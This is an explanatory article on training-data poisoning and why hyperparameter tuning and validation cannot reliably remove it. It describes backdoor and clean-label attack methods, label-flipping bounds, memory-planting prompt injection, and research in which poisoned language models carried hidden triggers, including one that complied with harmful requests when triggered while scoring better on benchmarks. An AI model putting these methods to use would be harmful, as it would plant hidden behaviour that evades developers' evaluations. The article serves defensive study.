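# Why hyperparameter tuning cannot undo training-data poisoning, and which defences come before training

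## What is training-data poisoning, and what does hyperparameter tuning control?

In training-data poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants harmful examples in the data a machine-learning model learns from, to change what the model does after training. The attacker may add new examples or alter the content or labels of existing ones. The poisoned share of the training data is called the contamination rate, α, and it can be very small. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a joint study in which 250 tampered documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in a large language model.

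*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the earliest known case of training-data poisoning to 2006. The target was software that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses separately from fitting the model, such as how long to train. Tuning means trying several combinations of these settings and keeping the one that scores best. When a model behaves badly, trying new settings is a natural response because it requires no new data. Whether this can help against poisoning depends first on where in a training run the poison enters and where tuning acts.

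### One training run, from collection to release

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, a study of poisoned labels, Dey and Islam (2026) repeatedly trained an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into classes.

The run begins with the developer collecting examples, each a photograph paired with a label. Dey and Islam used CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes such as truck, deer, dog and cat. In commercial work, the inputs often come from the open web and the labels from crowd workers or another model. Attackers poison the data at this stage, through whichever of these sources they can reach.

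Next the developer filters the data, removing duplicates, broken files and perhaps anything that looks suspicious. If a poisoned example gets through, ordinary training code treats it like any of the thousands of other examples.

The course page *Linear regression* distinguishes hyperparameters, the settings that the developer controls, from parameters, which training calculates. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside the model. Training adjusts them in many small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. A rate that is too low makes training slow, and one that is too high keeps the weights moving around the best values without settling. Batch size is the number of examples used to compute each step, and the number of epochs is the number of complete passes through the training data. Regularisation adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, and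 λ sets the strength of that penalty. Early stopping ends training once the score on held-back data stops improving.

Dey and Islam trained for 200 epochs in batches of 256, or roughly 39,000 steps. They started the learning rate at 0.1, cut it tenfold at epochs 75 and 125, and set weight decay, a form of regularisation, to 0.0002.

Fitting the weights comes next, and for this the training code needs something to make small. That quantity is the training objective. For each example zᵢ, a loss function ℓ measures how bad the model's answer is with weights θ, and the objective is the average over all N training examples:

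L(θ) = (1/N) · [ ℓ(θ; z₁) + ℓ(θ; z₂) + … + ℓ(θ; z_N) ]

Fleuret, in *Loss and risk*, calls this average the empirical risk. It is used in place of the expected loss on all the data the model will ever meet, which nobody can compute. This substitution is sound if the training examples are a representative sample of that data, but an attacker who plants examples makes the sample unrepresentative.

Once the weights are fitted, the developer scores the model on a validation set, which contains examples kept out of training. The developer then changes some settings, fits and scores the model again, and repeats the process before releasing the model from the best run. This loop, called hyperparameter tuning, starts after the data are fixed and does not change them.

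### What the attacker wants

Attackers on training data have pursued quite different ends, and the ends differ in how visible they are to the person doing the tuning.

Some attackers want to reduce a model's accuracy overall. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on spam filters in which the attacker wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. A filter trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail, and its owner could no longer rely on it. This damage usually shows up in ordinary evaluation scores.

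An error limited to inputs the attacker chose is much harder to notice. In the opening example of *MetaPoison* (2020), slight changes to some training images cause the trained classifier to label one photograph of a parrot as a dog, with high confidence. The attacker does not alter the parrot photograph, and the classifier still handles other images normally.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier for US street signs that recognised stop signs correctly unless they had a special sticker on them, in which case it reported a speed limit. In their scenario, the attacker ran the whole training process on the victim's behalf. But an attacker who controls only the data can also create a backdoor, by adding the trigger to some of the training images and giving those images the label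 the attacker wants. The model then learns to associate the trigger with that label. To activate the backdoor after training, someone still has to place the sticker on a sign.

A careful person reading through the data may not notice clean-label poisoning, because every label is correct, or looks correct, and the attacker changes only the inputs. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier. The attacker makes small changes to some cat pictures, which still look like cats and are still labelled "cat". After training, the model classifies one specific picture of a dog as a cat.

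One way to do it is feature collision. A neural network turns each image into a list of internal features before choosing a class, so the attacker adjusts the pixels of the cat pictures until their features nearly match those of the chosen dog picture. The network then learns to label that region of feature space "cat", and the dog picture falls inside it. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term, reported success in every attempt on a dog-against-fish task under transfer learning, where the victim adapts a ready-made network. When the victim retrained all the layers, attacks using 50 poisoned images succeeded up to 60% of the time.

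The attacker in such cases does not need any control over the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software labels it.

### Two scores for one model

Nearly all research on backdoors uses two measurements. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs that contain no trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For example, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tests backdoors that switch off a language model's safety training, and counts an attack as successful when the model answers when it should have refused.

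The two can diverge almost completely. Dey and Islam reproduced FLIP, an attack that changes labels but not images, the reverse of clean-label poisoning. It changed 1,500 of the 50,000 labels (α = 3%) to make the model classify any truck overlaid with a faint wave pattern as a deer. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 6 brightness levels out of 255.

| Training labels | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
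|---|---|---|
| All left as they were | 92.57% | 0.1% |
| 3% changed by the attacker | 89.47% | 99.73% |

Both classifiers look respectable if you read only the middle column, with one about three points better than the other. A developer who has only the poisoned data can't see the upper row, so they have no particular reason to find 89% suspicious.

The wave pattern appears in none of the training images. The attacker first trains other models on a copy of the data with the pattern added, records how their weights change, and then searches for label changes on the untouched images that would make a new model's weights change in the same way.

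The figures in the lower row are averages over three runs that differed little, but they are not typical of every trigger. When Dey and Islam used a small high-contrast patch instead of the wave, with the same number of changed labels, they got an attack success rate of only 32.4%, compared with a published 99.9%.

An attack success rate also needs a baseline. A model trained on correct labels still classifies 6.1% of dog images containing the trigger as cats, because the two animals look alike, but it almost never classifies a truck as a deer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) therefore also computes both scores on a clean model, using the same triggered inputs. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) counts only inputs from outside the attacker's target class, because a deer classified as a deer would otherwise count as a success.

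The developer can calculate clean accuracy on any decent validation set but cannot calculate the attack success rate without knowing the trigger. Tuning therefore selects hyperparameters for clean accuracy, without taking the attack success rate into account.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Security researchers call such a set of assumptions a threat model. The usual threat model for poisoning gives the attacker little control over training. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for language models, lets the attacker add a small number of examples to the training data but change nothing else, including the starting weights, the training algorithm and the order of the data. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) assumes the attacker has no access to the loss, the training schedule or the design of the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs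 Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) fixes the number of examples the attacker may change but allows any change to them. Under all three threat models, the victim trains the model and chooses the hyperparameters.

The literature makes much more generous assumptions about what the attacker knows. In the white-box case, the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its hyperparameters, while in the black-box case the attacker knows almost nothing. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) assumes an attacker in between, who may know the clean data and the hyperparameters but not the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the batches. The attack therefore has to work with any seed.

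An attacker's knowledge of the model does matter. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) found that attacks designed from the training data alone were weak and often failed against deep networks. But attackers who lack the details of a model can often train a stand-in on similar data, design the poison against that, and rely on it to work on the real target too. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, describes this as the standard method. Keeping one's settings secret is therefore a weak defence.

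The defender controls the training and can see the data, including the poison. Some defenders also have a trusted set, a small collection of examples known to be free of poison. In Dey and Islam's setting, the defender has neither a trusted set nor any warning that an attack has taken place.

### Two things that are not poisoning

News reports often confuse poisoning with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a finished language model will read. The model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a web page can act as a command. The ITPro article includes an example of prompt injection in its discussion of data poisoning. Microsoft researchers found 31 companies planting hidden prompts behind "summarise with AI" buttons to get assistants to recommend their brands. Those prompts reached the assistant's memory but did not alter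 its weights, so a user can remove them by deleting the text. Poisoned training data alters the weights themselves, so a user cannot remove its effects that way.

Accidental label errors also affect the weights, and training code processes them in the same way as poison, but they aren't aimed at a target. If 1,500 labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong by chance, about 150 of them would be on truck images, which make up a tenth of the set. In the attack that Dey and Islam reproduced, 1,297 of the 1,500 were. Cinà and colleagues make the same point about attacks on overall accuracy, where flipping labels at random can do far less damage than flipping the same number of well-chosen ones. A training method that tolerates a given rate of accidental errors may therefore not tolerate the same rate of deliberate ones.

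### The claim to be tested

With regularisation included, the quantity that training tries to make small is

L(θ) + λ · ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and the rule for early stopping appear nowhere in this expression. They govern how the training code moves through the possible weights and where it halts. Regularisation strength does appear, so it would be wrong to claim that no hyperparameter touches the objective. But the penalty depends on the weights alone and is the same whichever examples an attacker has tampered with.

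Poisoned examples contribute to the training loss L(θ) in the same way as clean ones. At a contamination rate of α, the attacker supplies αN of the N examples, and training minimises the average loss over all of them. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines data poisoning as manipulation that makes standard training "inadvertently optimize an adversarial objective".

Poisoning changes the average loss in the training objective, while tuning changes how training minimises that objective and, through λ, how strongly training favours small weights. Tuning may still help, because a run that stops early or keeps its weights close to zero may never reach the solution the attacker prepared.

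## Why does poisoned data change what is learned whatever the settings?

The training objective averages the loss over all the examples, so it splits into a part from the clean examples and a part from the poisoned ones. Let L_clean(θ) be the average loss of a model with weights θ on the clean examples, and L_poison(θ) its average loss on the poisoned ones. At a contamination rate of α,

L(θ) = (1 − α) · L_clean(θ) + α · L_poison(θ)

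Training code works only with the sum of the clean and poisoned losses. At each step it computes the gradient of that sum, the direction in which it rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. This gradient combines the gradients of the two losses in the same proportions as the sum, so every step mixes a strong pull towards fitting the clean data with a weaker pull towards fitting the attacker's. The weights settle where the two pulls cancel. At that point the model could usually fit the clean examples better, but only by fitting the poisoned ones worse.

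Changing the learning rate, the batch size or the number of epochs doesn't move the point where the pulls cancel.

### One number fitted to a hundred values

Suppose that a model consists of one number, w, which has to summarise 100 measurements. Ninety-five of them are genuine and equal 3. An attacker planted the other five, which equal 23, so α = 0.05. If the loss on each measurement is its squared distance from w, the objective is

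L(w) = 0.95 · (w − 3)² + 0.05 · (w − 23)² = (w − 4)² + 19

The minimum is at w = 4, the mean of all 100 values. The clean values alone would give 3.

Gradient descent with step size s replaces w by w − 2s(w − 4) at each step, which multiplies the distance from 4 by 1 − 2s. Any s between 0 and 1 shrinks that distance towards zero, so the model converges to 4. With s = 0.5 it reaches 4 in a single step, and with s = 0.01 it needs about 300 steps to get within 0.01 of it. At s = 1 a run that starts from 0 jumps between 0 and 8 forever, and above 1 the jumps grow, so the model doesn't converge at all.

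Training in batches makes the updates to w noisier but doesn't change the value it settles around. A batch of 20 values contains one poisoned value on average, and a batch with exactly one has a mean of 4. Batches with no poisoned values pull w towards 3 and batches with two pull it towards 5, but over many batches these pulls average out to 4.

Regularisation does change the answer. Adding a penalty λw² moves the minimum to 4/(1 + λ), so λ = 1/3 recovers exactly 3. But this λ shrinks every answer by a quarter, so on clean data it gives 2.25. It recovers 3 here only because the shrinkage happens to cancel the attacker's change. Had the attacker planted −17 instead of 23, the mean would have been 2, and the same penalty would have lowered it further, to 1.5.

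Early stopping has the same weakness. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, the run goes like this:

| Step | w on the poisoned data | w on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 2.36 | 1.77 |
| 6 | 2.95 | 2.21 |
| 8 | 3.33 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 3.95 | 2.97 |

At step 6 the poisoned run passes very close to the right answer, w = 3. A developer couldn't tell this from the objective, which is 20.1 at that step and keeps falling towards 19. Testing on held-back values with the same 5% of poison wouldn't help either, because w = 4 scores better on them than w = 3. A few trusted values would help, since the developer could use them to choose λ or the stopping step.

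The further away the attacker places the poisoned values, the larger the error. Five values of 2,003 would have moved the answer to 103. With squared error, a single example can move the answer by any amount, whereas the median of the hundred values would have stayed at 3 throughout.

This one-number example has a single minimum, but a neural network's objective has many low points, and the learning rate or batch size can influence which one a run ends up in. The example therefore can't rule out a setting that lets a network avoid the poison's effect. A more general argument assumes nothing about the model or the training method.

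### Two truths behind one dataset

Suppose a spam filter receives only two kinds of message, letters from friends and newsletters. Letters are always wanted. Newsletters are either all wanted or all spam, depending on the owner, and the filter has to learn which from labelled messages. Eight out of nine genuine messages are letters.

An attacker supplies 100 of the 1,000 training messages, so α = 0.1. All 100 are newsletters with the wrong label. The other 900 are genuine and have correct labels, which makes 800 letters and 100 newsletters. The training set then looks like this:

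| Message and its label | If newsletters are wanted | If newsletters are spam |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, "wanted" | 800, all genuine | 800, all genuine |
| Newsletter, "wanted" | 100, all genuine | 100, all planted |
| Newsletter, "spam" | 100, all planted | 100, all genuine |

The learning program receives the messages and their labels but is not told which messages are planted. The counts are the same in both columns, so the program gets the same input in both cases and must produce the same filter. If that filter always treats newsletters one way, it is right for one owner and misjudges every newsletter for the other. Newsletters make up a ninth of genuine mail, so the error for the second owner is 11.1%. A larger sample does not help, because ten million messages in these proportions would be just as ambiguous.

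To find the general limit, let ε be the share of genuine inputs on which the two possible truths disagree. Genuine examples of those inputs make up (1 − α)ε of the training data. The attacker needs to match them with an equal quantity of wrongly labelled ones, which takes (1 − α)ε = α, or

ε = α / (1 − α)

Kearns and Li proved this limit in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), using separate streams of positive and negative examples. The spam filter example follows a simpler, single-stream version from Diochnos's *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026). The proof requires only that two candidate rules agree on one input and disagree on another. It holds for any learning algorithm, regardless of how much computing power it uses, how many examples it gets or what kind of model it produces.

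Kearns and Li state the limit in terms of the contamination rate. A learner that must keep its error below ε can't tolerate a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more, so 90% accuracy requires less than about 9.1% contamination. An attacker who controls a larger share of the data can make the extra examples honest, and the learner still can't tell the two cases apart.

### When the attacker picks the examples

In the malicious noise model that Kearns and Li studied, chance decides which examples the attacker gets to write. This reasonably describes someone who can add material to a collection but can't change the rest. Someone who can edit the collection has more power. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) introduced a model of this case in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, where the attacker sees the whole clean sample and then chooses a share α of the examples to replace.

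If 800 of 1,000 genuine messages are letters and 200 are newsletters, an attacker can relabel 100 of the newsletters, so α is again 0.1. The result is 800 letters, 100 newsletters marked "wanted" and 100 marked "spam", the same dataset as in the table above. But newsletters are now a fifth of genuine mail, so a filter that guesses wrongly about them has an error of 20%. In general, the disputed inputs can make up 2α of genuine data, and the attacker alters half of them. The best error that a deterministic predictor (one that always gives the same answer to the same input) can guarantee is therefore 2α.

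Blanc (2026) notes in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that, for deterministic predictors, ordinary loss minimisation already reaches both limits. Loss minimisation here means choosing, from a given class of rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest training labels. With enough data, the true rule disagrees with at most a share α of the training data, so the chosen rule must also stay within α, because it does at least as well.

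Under malicious noise, the worst case is that all those disagreements fall on genuine examples. Genuine examples make up 1 − α of the data, so the error on them is α/(1 − α). Under nasty noise, the chosen rule may also be wrong about the original versions of the examples the attacker replaced. This can add another α, bringing the worst-case error to 2α. No other deterministic method has a better worst case.

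Squared error did far worse than counting disagreements in the one-number example. When disagreements are counted, each example adds at most one to the total, so an attacker gains nothing by making a planted example more extreme.

### Predictors that flip a coin

A filter could also toss a coin for every newsletter. It would then misjudge half of them for either owner, which is 5.6% of genuine mail in the first version of the example and 10% in the second. Theorists had known since 1999 that randomness could help in this way, but for sample sizes of practical interest they had only brought the malicious-noise error down by a factor of 6/7. In April 2026 Blanc worked out the best achievable errors exactly. At α = 0.1 they are as follows, leaving out a small extra term that shrinks as the sample grows:

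| What the attacker does | Best deterministic predictor | Best randomised predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a random share α of the examples (malicious noise) | α/(1 − α) = 11.1% | ½ · α/(1 − α) = 5.6% |
| Picks a share α and replaces it (nasty noise) | 2α = 20% | 3α/2 = 15% |
| The same, but the learner knows how often each genuine input occurs | 2α = 20% | α = 10% |
| Picks a share α and changes only the labels | 2α = 20% | α = 10% |

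*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the highest tolerable rate of malicious noise as 2ε/(1 + 2ε). Setting this rate equal to α and solving for ε gives the first randomised limit, ½ · α/(1 − α).

The 15% in the second row comes from an attack that removes part of the genuine data. Suppose that, out of 1,000 genuine messages, 100 are newsletters, 100 come from one particular shop and 800 come from hundreds of other senders, a few from each. The attacker replaces nearly all of the shop's messages with wrongly labelled newsletters, and gives the shop's few remaining messages the wrong label too.

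The learner now has about 200 newsletters with evenly split labels, and about 800 messages from small senders whose labels look consistent. The shop appears to be another small sender, so the learner learns its false label and misclassifies a tenth of genuine mail. Newsletters make up another tenth, and the learner can only guess their labels at random, which adds 5% and brings the total error to 15%.

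Someone who knew how much mail the shop normally sends would notice that it had almost vanished. This is why the third row is lower. Blanc's learner for that case needs only an untampered, unlabelled sample of the genuine inputs, not a complete description of them.

The lower errors come from a different learning algorithm. For malicious noise, Blanc's algorithm keeps a weighted mixture of candidate rules. It repeatedly searches for the candidate that would make the current mixture perform worst if it were the true rule, and moves the mixture towards it. To classify an input, the finished predictor usually draws seven rules from the mixture and takes a majority vote. Each search is an ordinary loss-minimisation problem with some examples weighted more heavily. The method therefore builds on standard training, but no choice of learning rate or λ turns standard training into it.

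### A hyperparameter search is also a learner

These limits still apply when a developer tries many training runs, because the proof depends only on what goes into the learner and what comes out. A hyperparameter search, including all its fitting and scoring, is a single procedure that turns a dataset into a predictor. Given the same 1,000 messages, it returns the same filter whether newsletters are wanted or spam. If the search uses random numbers, it returns each filter with the same probability in both cases. Blanc states the lower bound for nasty noise for "any (possibly randomized) algorithm", which includes a search over ten thousand combinations.

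The search fails because the held-back newsletters have evenly split labels, like the ones used for fitting. A filter that passes all newsletters and a filter that blocks them all would each score about 90% on validation, and nothing in the data favours either.

When the data are clean, a standard way to make an unreliable learner reliable is to run it several times and keep the model with the best validation score, measured on held-back examples. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, point out that the usual justification for this fails under nasty noise. The attacker has seen the whole sample, including the examples the developer will hold back, so the models and the held-back examples are no longer independent.

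Blanc and colleagues construct a selection procedure that takes a learner with low average error under nasty noise and produces one that almost always has about the same error. This makes the low error dependable, but it doesn't guarantee an error below the original average.

The proof assumes that the contaminated sample is the learner's only source of information, so it doesn't apply when the learner also has data from outside that sample. One newsletter with a trustworthy label is enough to show which kind of owner the filter has, and the 200 newsletters in the poisoned data then no longer matter. Twenty trusted messages picked at random from genuine mail would include at least one newsletter about nine times in ten. Setting aside part of the poisoned data doesn't make its labels trustworthy, however carefully the developer guards that part afterwards.

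### How far the worst case is from the usual one

All of these are worst-case limits. An α of 0.1 means that an attacker can force an error of 11% or 20% on some task, not that every poisoned model has that much error. Kearns and Li assumed an attacker who knows the correct rule to be learned, the distribution of genuine inputs and the internal state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power.

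Random label errors are much less harmful. If each label is wrong with probability α, independently of everything else, a rule's rate of disagreement with the labels is, as Diochnos shows,

disagreement = α + (1 − 2α) · true error

When labels are flipped at random with probability α = 0.1, a perfect rule disagrees with 10% of them, a rule with a true error of 5% disagrees with 14%, and one with a true error of 20% disagrees with 26%. The order stays the same, so the rule that fits the noisy labels best is also the best rule. The differences between rules shrink, however, so the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2α)² times as many examples to detect them, or 25 times as many at α = 0.4. With enough data, the learner can tolerate any α below one half.

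Labels chosen by an adversary are no worse than labels flipped at random, as long as the examples are still picked at random. The adversary can then only flip a label or leave it alone, and each label left alone makes the true rule fit the data better. Diochnos proves that the same number of examples is enough.

The protection disappears once the attacker can choose which examples to relabel. Diochnos illustrates this with inputs that are strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely, and rules that depend only on how many ones a string contains. The attacker selects some of these counts, say enough to cover a fifth of all inputs, and flips the labels of slightly more than half of the training examples that have those counts. This changes slightly more than 10% of all labels. Most examples with each selected count now have the false label, so every rule that minimises the loss gets all of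 those inputs wrong, an error of 20%. With random flips at the same rate, loss minimisation would have found the right rule.

The spam-filter proofs rely on one input that appears repeatedly with contradictory labels, which Blanc calls a heavy point. Blanc notes that a practitioner could often memorise the right label for such an input. Where no input is that common, a deterministic predictor can come close to the lower errors of randomised predictors, but this takes a learner like Blanc's. In Diochnos's example, each string is rare, and ordinary loss minimisation still gives an error of 2α.

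In another respect, the limits understate the learner's difficulty because they ignore computing time. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be intractable even for simple classes of rules. Diochnos gives Angluin and Laird's proof that this is NP-hard for rules that just list which features must be present.

Stronger guarantees are possible when the genuine inputs follow a bell curve or a similarly regular distribution. For classifiers that divide such inputs with a flat boundary, *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) shows that an efficient algorithm can tolerate a contamination rate proportional to its target error, which matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. Without any assumption about the inputs, the general analysis of efficient learning that Shen cites guarantees tolerance only of a rate proportional to the target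 error divided by the number of features, which is tiny for data with thousands of features.

Choosing which examples to corrupt also helps an attacker more when the learner has limited computing power. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues construct tasks that efficient algorithms can learn to high accuracy at some rate of malicious noise. With nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate, no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on them, and the ratio between the two rates can be made arbitrarily large. These tasks are artificial, and the result applies when the learner knows the distribution of the inputs. For efficient algorithms that must work on any distribution, Blanc and colleagues prove that the two kinds of noise are nearly equivalent.

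### Why backdoors need a separate argument

The limits above all apply to errors on genuine inputs, and a backdoor causes hardly any of those. The street-sign classifier, for example, still recognised stop signs that had no sticker. A predictor can meet the strictest requirement on its average error and still do whatever the attacker wants when the trigger appears.

The theory measures error as an average over genuine data. Kearns and Li remark that a learner can ignore inputs that genuine data almost never contain, since mistakes on them barely change the average. They also point out that a malicious attacker can fill the training data with inputs that have zero probability in genuine data. Diochnos notes that a rule can agree with the truth on every input that occurs and differ from it everywhere else. An attacker who puts a rare trigger into the training data uses all these facts.

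A second number in the earlier model shows what happens to the objective. Let the prediction be w + b·t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The 95 clean values of 3 come without the trigger, and the five planted values of 23 come with it:

L(w, b) = 0.95 · (w − 3)² + 0.05 · (w + b − 23)²

With only w, the best fit was a value between 3 and 23. With b added, w = 3 and b = 20 fit all 100 values perfectly, so both parts of the loss are zero. The clean part doesn't contain b, so adding more clean data without the trigger doesn't push b back towards zero.

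The contamination rate, α, matters much less here too. In the one-number model, the attacker's push was 20α, so a lower α meant a smaller error. In the two-number model, the minimum is at b = 20 for any α above zero. A lower α only slows the approach to that minimum, because the gradient with respect to b is proportional to α.

This slowness gives the settings some influence. With a step size of 0.1 and both numbers starting at 0, b is only 1.26 after 6 steps, while w is 2.93. After 500 steps, b is 19.83 and w is 3.01. Stopping at step 6 would have kept most of the backdoor out, but a developer comparing the two runs on clean values would keep the longer one because its w is closer to 3.

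A penalty on both numbers, λ(w² + b²), also weakens the trigger. With λ = 0.05, the minimum moves to b = 9.83 and w = 3.34, which roughly halves the trigger's effect but makes the clean prediction about a tenth too high. The rarer the poison, the more the penalty suppresses it, since b is proportional to α/(α + λ). But the penalty equally weakens any genuine feature that appears in 5% of examples. If t stood for a rare disease that raises the measurement from 3 to 23, the model would underestimate the disease's effect by about half.

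A neural network separates its responses to clean and triggered inputs less fully than this, because the same weights produce both, so the argument applies to the extent that the network is flexible enough to fit both at once. Attacks that contradict the clean data do noticeably reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The truck attack that Dey and Islam reproduced, which mislabelled ordinary images, reduced it by about three points. An attacker who adds the trigger to the training images avoids most of that conflict, because the clean examples provide little evidence about inputs that contain the trigger. The poisoned data are the same photographs and labels that an honest collector would have gathered if a sticker really did turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign.

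## What can a hyperparameter search achieve on poisoned data?

A hyperparameter search consists of two minimisation problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is ordinary training: with the settings fixed, find the weights that best fit the training data. The outer problem is to find the settings whose fitted weights do best on the validation data. Let h stand for all the settings, including λ, and let V(θ) be the average loss of weights θ on the validation examples. The search then looks for

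h* = argmin_h V(θ*(h)), where θ*(h) = argmin_θ [ L(θ) + λ · ‖θ‖² ]

Here argmin_h means "the value of h that makes what follows smallest". For the learning rate and other settings that don't appear in the inner expression, θ*(h) stands for the weights when the run stops. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, use this formulation to work out how much an attacker can damage a model whose developer also tunes the settings.

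Grid search handles the outer problem by training a model from scratch for every combination on a list. Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to pick the next combination, which saves some runs. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trace the effect of a small change in λ on V back through the training steps, and use the result to adjust λ. This needs only shortened training runs, but it can get stuck at a value that is better only than nearby values. A better search method reduces the computation needed, but the search still depends on V.

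Poisoned training examples always affect the inner problem. Whether poison also affects the outer problem depends on where the validation data come from. In cross-validation, the developer divides one dataset into, say, five parts and validates on each part in turn after training on the other four. If that dataset contains poison, the training and validation data in every split will normally contain it too.

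### The validation data decide the result

The earlier example of fitting one number to a hundred values shows how much depends on V. Ninety-five of the values were genuine 3s and five were planted 23s, and training with a penalty gave w = 4/(1 + λ). Now suppose the developer has more values for validation and can choose any λ ≥ 0.

| Poison in the training data | Poison in the validation data | λ with the best score | Fitted w |
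|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 4 |
| 5% | 1% | 1/4 | 3.2 |
| 5% | None | 1/3 | 3 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 5 |
| 10% | None | 2/3 | 3 |

When the validation data contain the same 5% of poison, V is the same function that training minimised. Any penalty makes the score worse, so the search selects λ = 0 and leaves all of the error from the poison uncorrected. With trusted validation values, V(w) = (w − 3)², and the search selects λ = 1/3. If 10 of the 100 training values are poisoned, their mean is 5, and the search with trusted validation values selects λ = 2/3.

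In each row, the search has moved w to the mean of the validation values, so the remaining error depends on the poison in the validation data, not on the amount in the training data. This holds only while shrinking w can bring it to the right value. If the planted values are −17, as in the earlier variant, a search using the trusted set selects λ = 0 and leaves w at 2. The developer would see a validation loss of 1 where zero was possible, but couldn't reduce it by changing λ.

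A developer who has some trusted values could also average only those and ignore the rest, which works when the model has a single parameter. A model with thousands of weights needs many more examples than most developers can vouch for, but a few hundred trusted examples may be enough to choose a single hyperparameter λ.

### Clean validation data can miss a backdoor

A trusted set is much less useful against a backdoor, because its examples don't contain the trigger. In the earlier two-number model, where b is what the trigger adds to the prediction, V on trusted values is still (w − 3)², which doesn't depend on b.

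Two values of λ get a perfect score on the trusted set in that model. With λ = 0, training gives w = 3 and b = 20, so the trigger adds 20 to the prediction and the backdoor is intact. With λ ≈ 0.28, training gives w = 3 and b = 3, so the trigger adds only 3 and most of the backdoor is gone. The tie depends on these particular numbers, but it shows how poorly the score measures the backdoor.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* provides a comparison for a real language model. The researchers took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at step 142,000 of its 143,000-step training run. They gave it five batches of poisoned text, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words, and then finished the run on clean text. These are its scores on eight standard tests of reasoning, reading and general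 knowledge, as fractions of 1:

| Benchmark | Clean Pythia | Backdoored Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.329 | 0.326 |
| ARC Easy | 0.685 | 0.687 |
| Lambada | 0.688 | 0.691 |
| LogiQA | 0.230 | 0.220 |
| PIQA | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| SciQ | 0.911 | 0.917 |
| WinoGrande | 0.626 | 0.626 |
| HellaSwag | 0.496 | 0.497 |

The backdoored model scores slightly higher than the clean model on four tests, slightly lower on three and the same on one. The largest gap is 0.010, on LogiQA, which is smaller than the 0.015 difference between the clean model's published score on that test and the researchers' own measurement of it. The 995 clean batches at the end of the run had weakened the backdoor somewhat, so these scores don't compare the models with the backdoor at full strength.

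In a second experiment, the poisoned model scored higher than the unpoisoned one. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on 1,000 examples. In the poisoned version, 100 of the examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, and it did so 96% of the time. The poisoned model answered 75% of ARC Easy questions correctly, compared with 50% for a model fine-tuned without poison. The scores were 54% and 41% on ARC Challenge and 69% and 58% on PIQA, so a developer choosing between the two models by these scores would release the one with the backdoor.

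That doesn't mean poison improves a model. Both versions did worse than the original Llama, partly because fine-tuning on free-form answers had made them less reliable at answering multiple-choice questions with a letter. The researchers suspect that the poisoned version kept more of its ability because its training data were more varied. They tested only one model of each kind, with 100 questions per benchmark. The poisoned model did do worse on one test, refusing 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 29% for the other fine-tuned version and 6% for the original. But a developer could easily attribute that to overcautious safety training.

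Adding guessed triggers to the validation set is unlikely to help much, because a guess would have to be nearly exact. The researchers also tested the poisoned Llama with phrases that resembled the real trigger, and it behaved normally on 93% of them.

### Choosing the penalty on trusted data

An attacker who tries to raise a model's overall error is easier to counter with a trusted set, because the damage shows up on clean examples. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each input feature a weight and adds up the results, to tell handwritten zeros from eights, T-shirts from pullovers, and dogs from fish.

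The experiments assume a worst-case attacker, who knows the training data, the model and even the trusted set. The attacker chooses the poisoned examples P to make the validation loss as large as possible, while the developer chooses λ to make it as small as possible:

min over λ, max over P, of V(θ*(λ, P))

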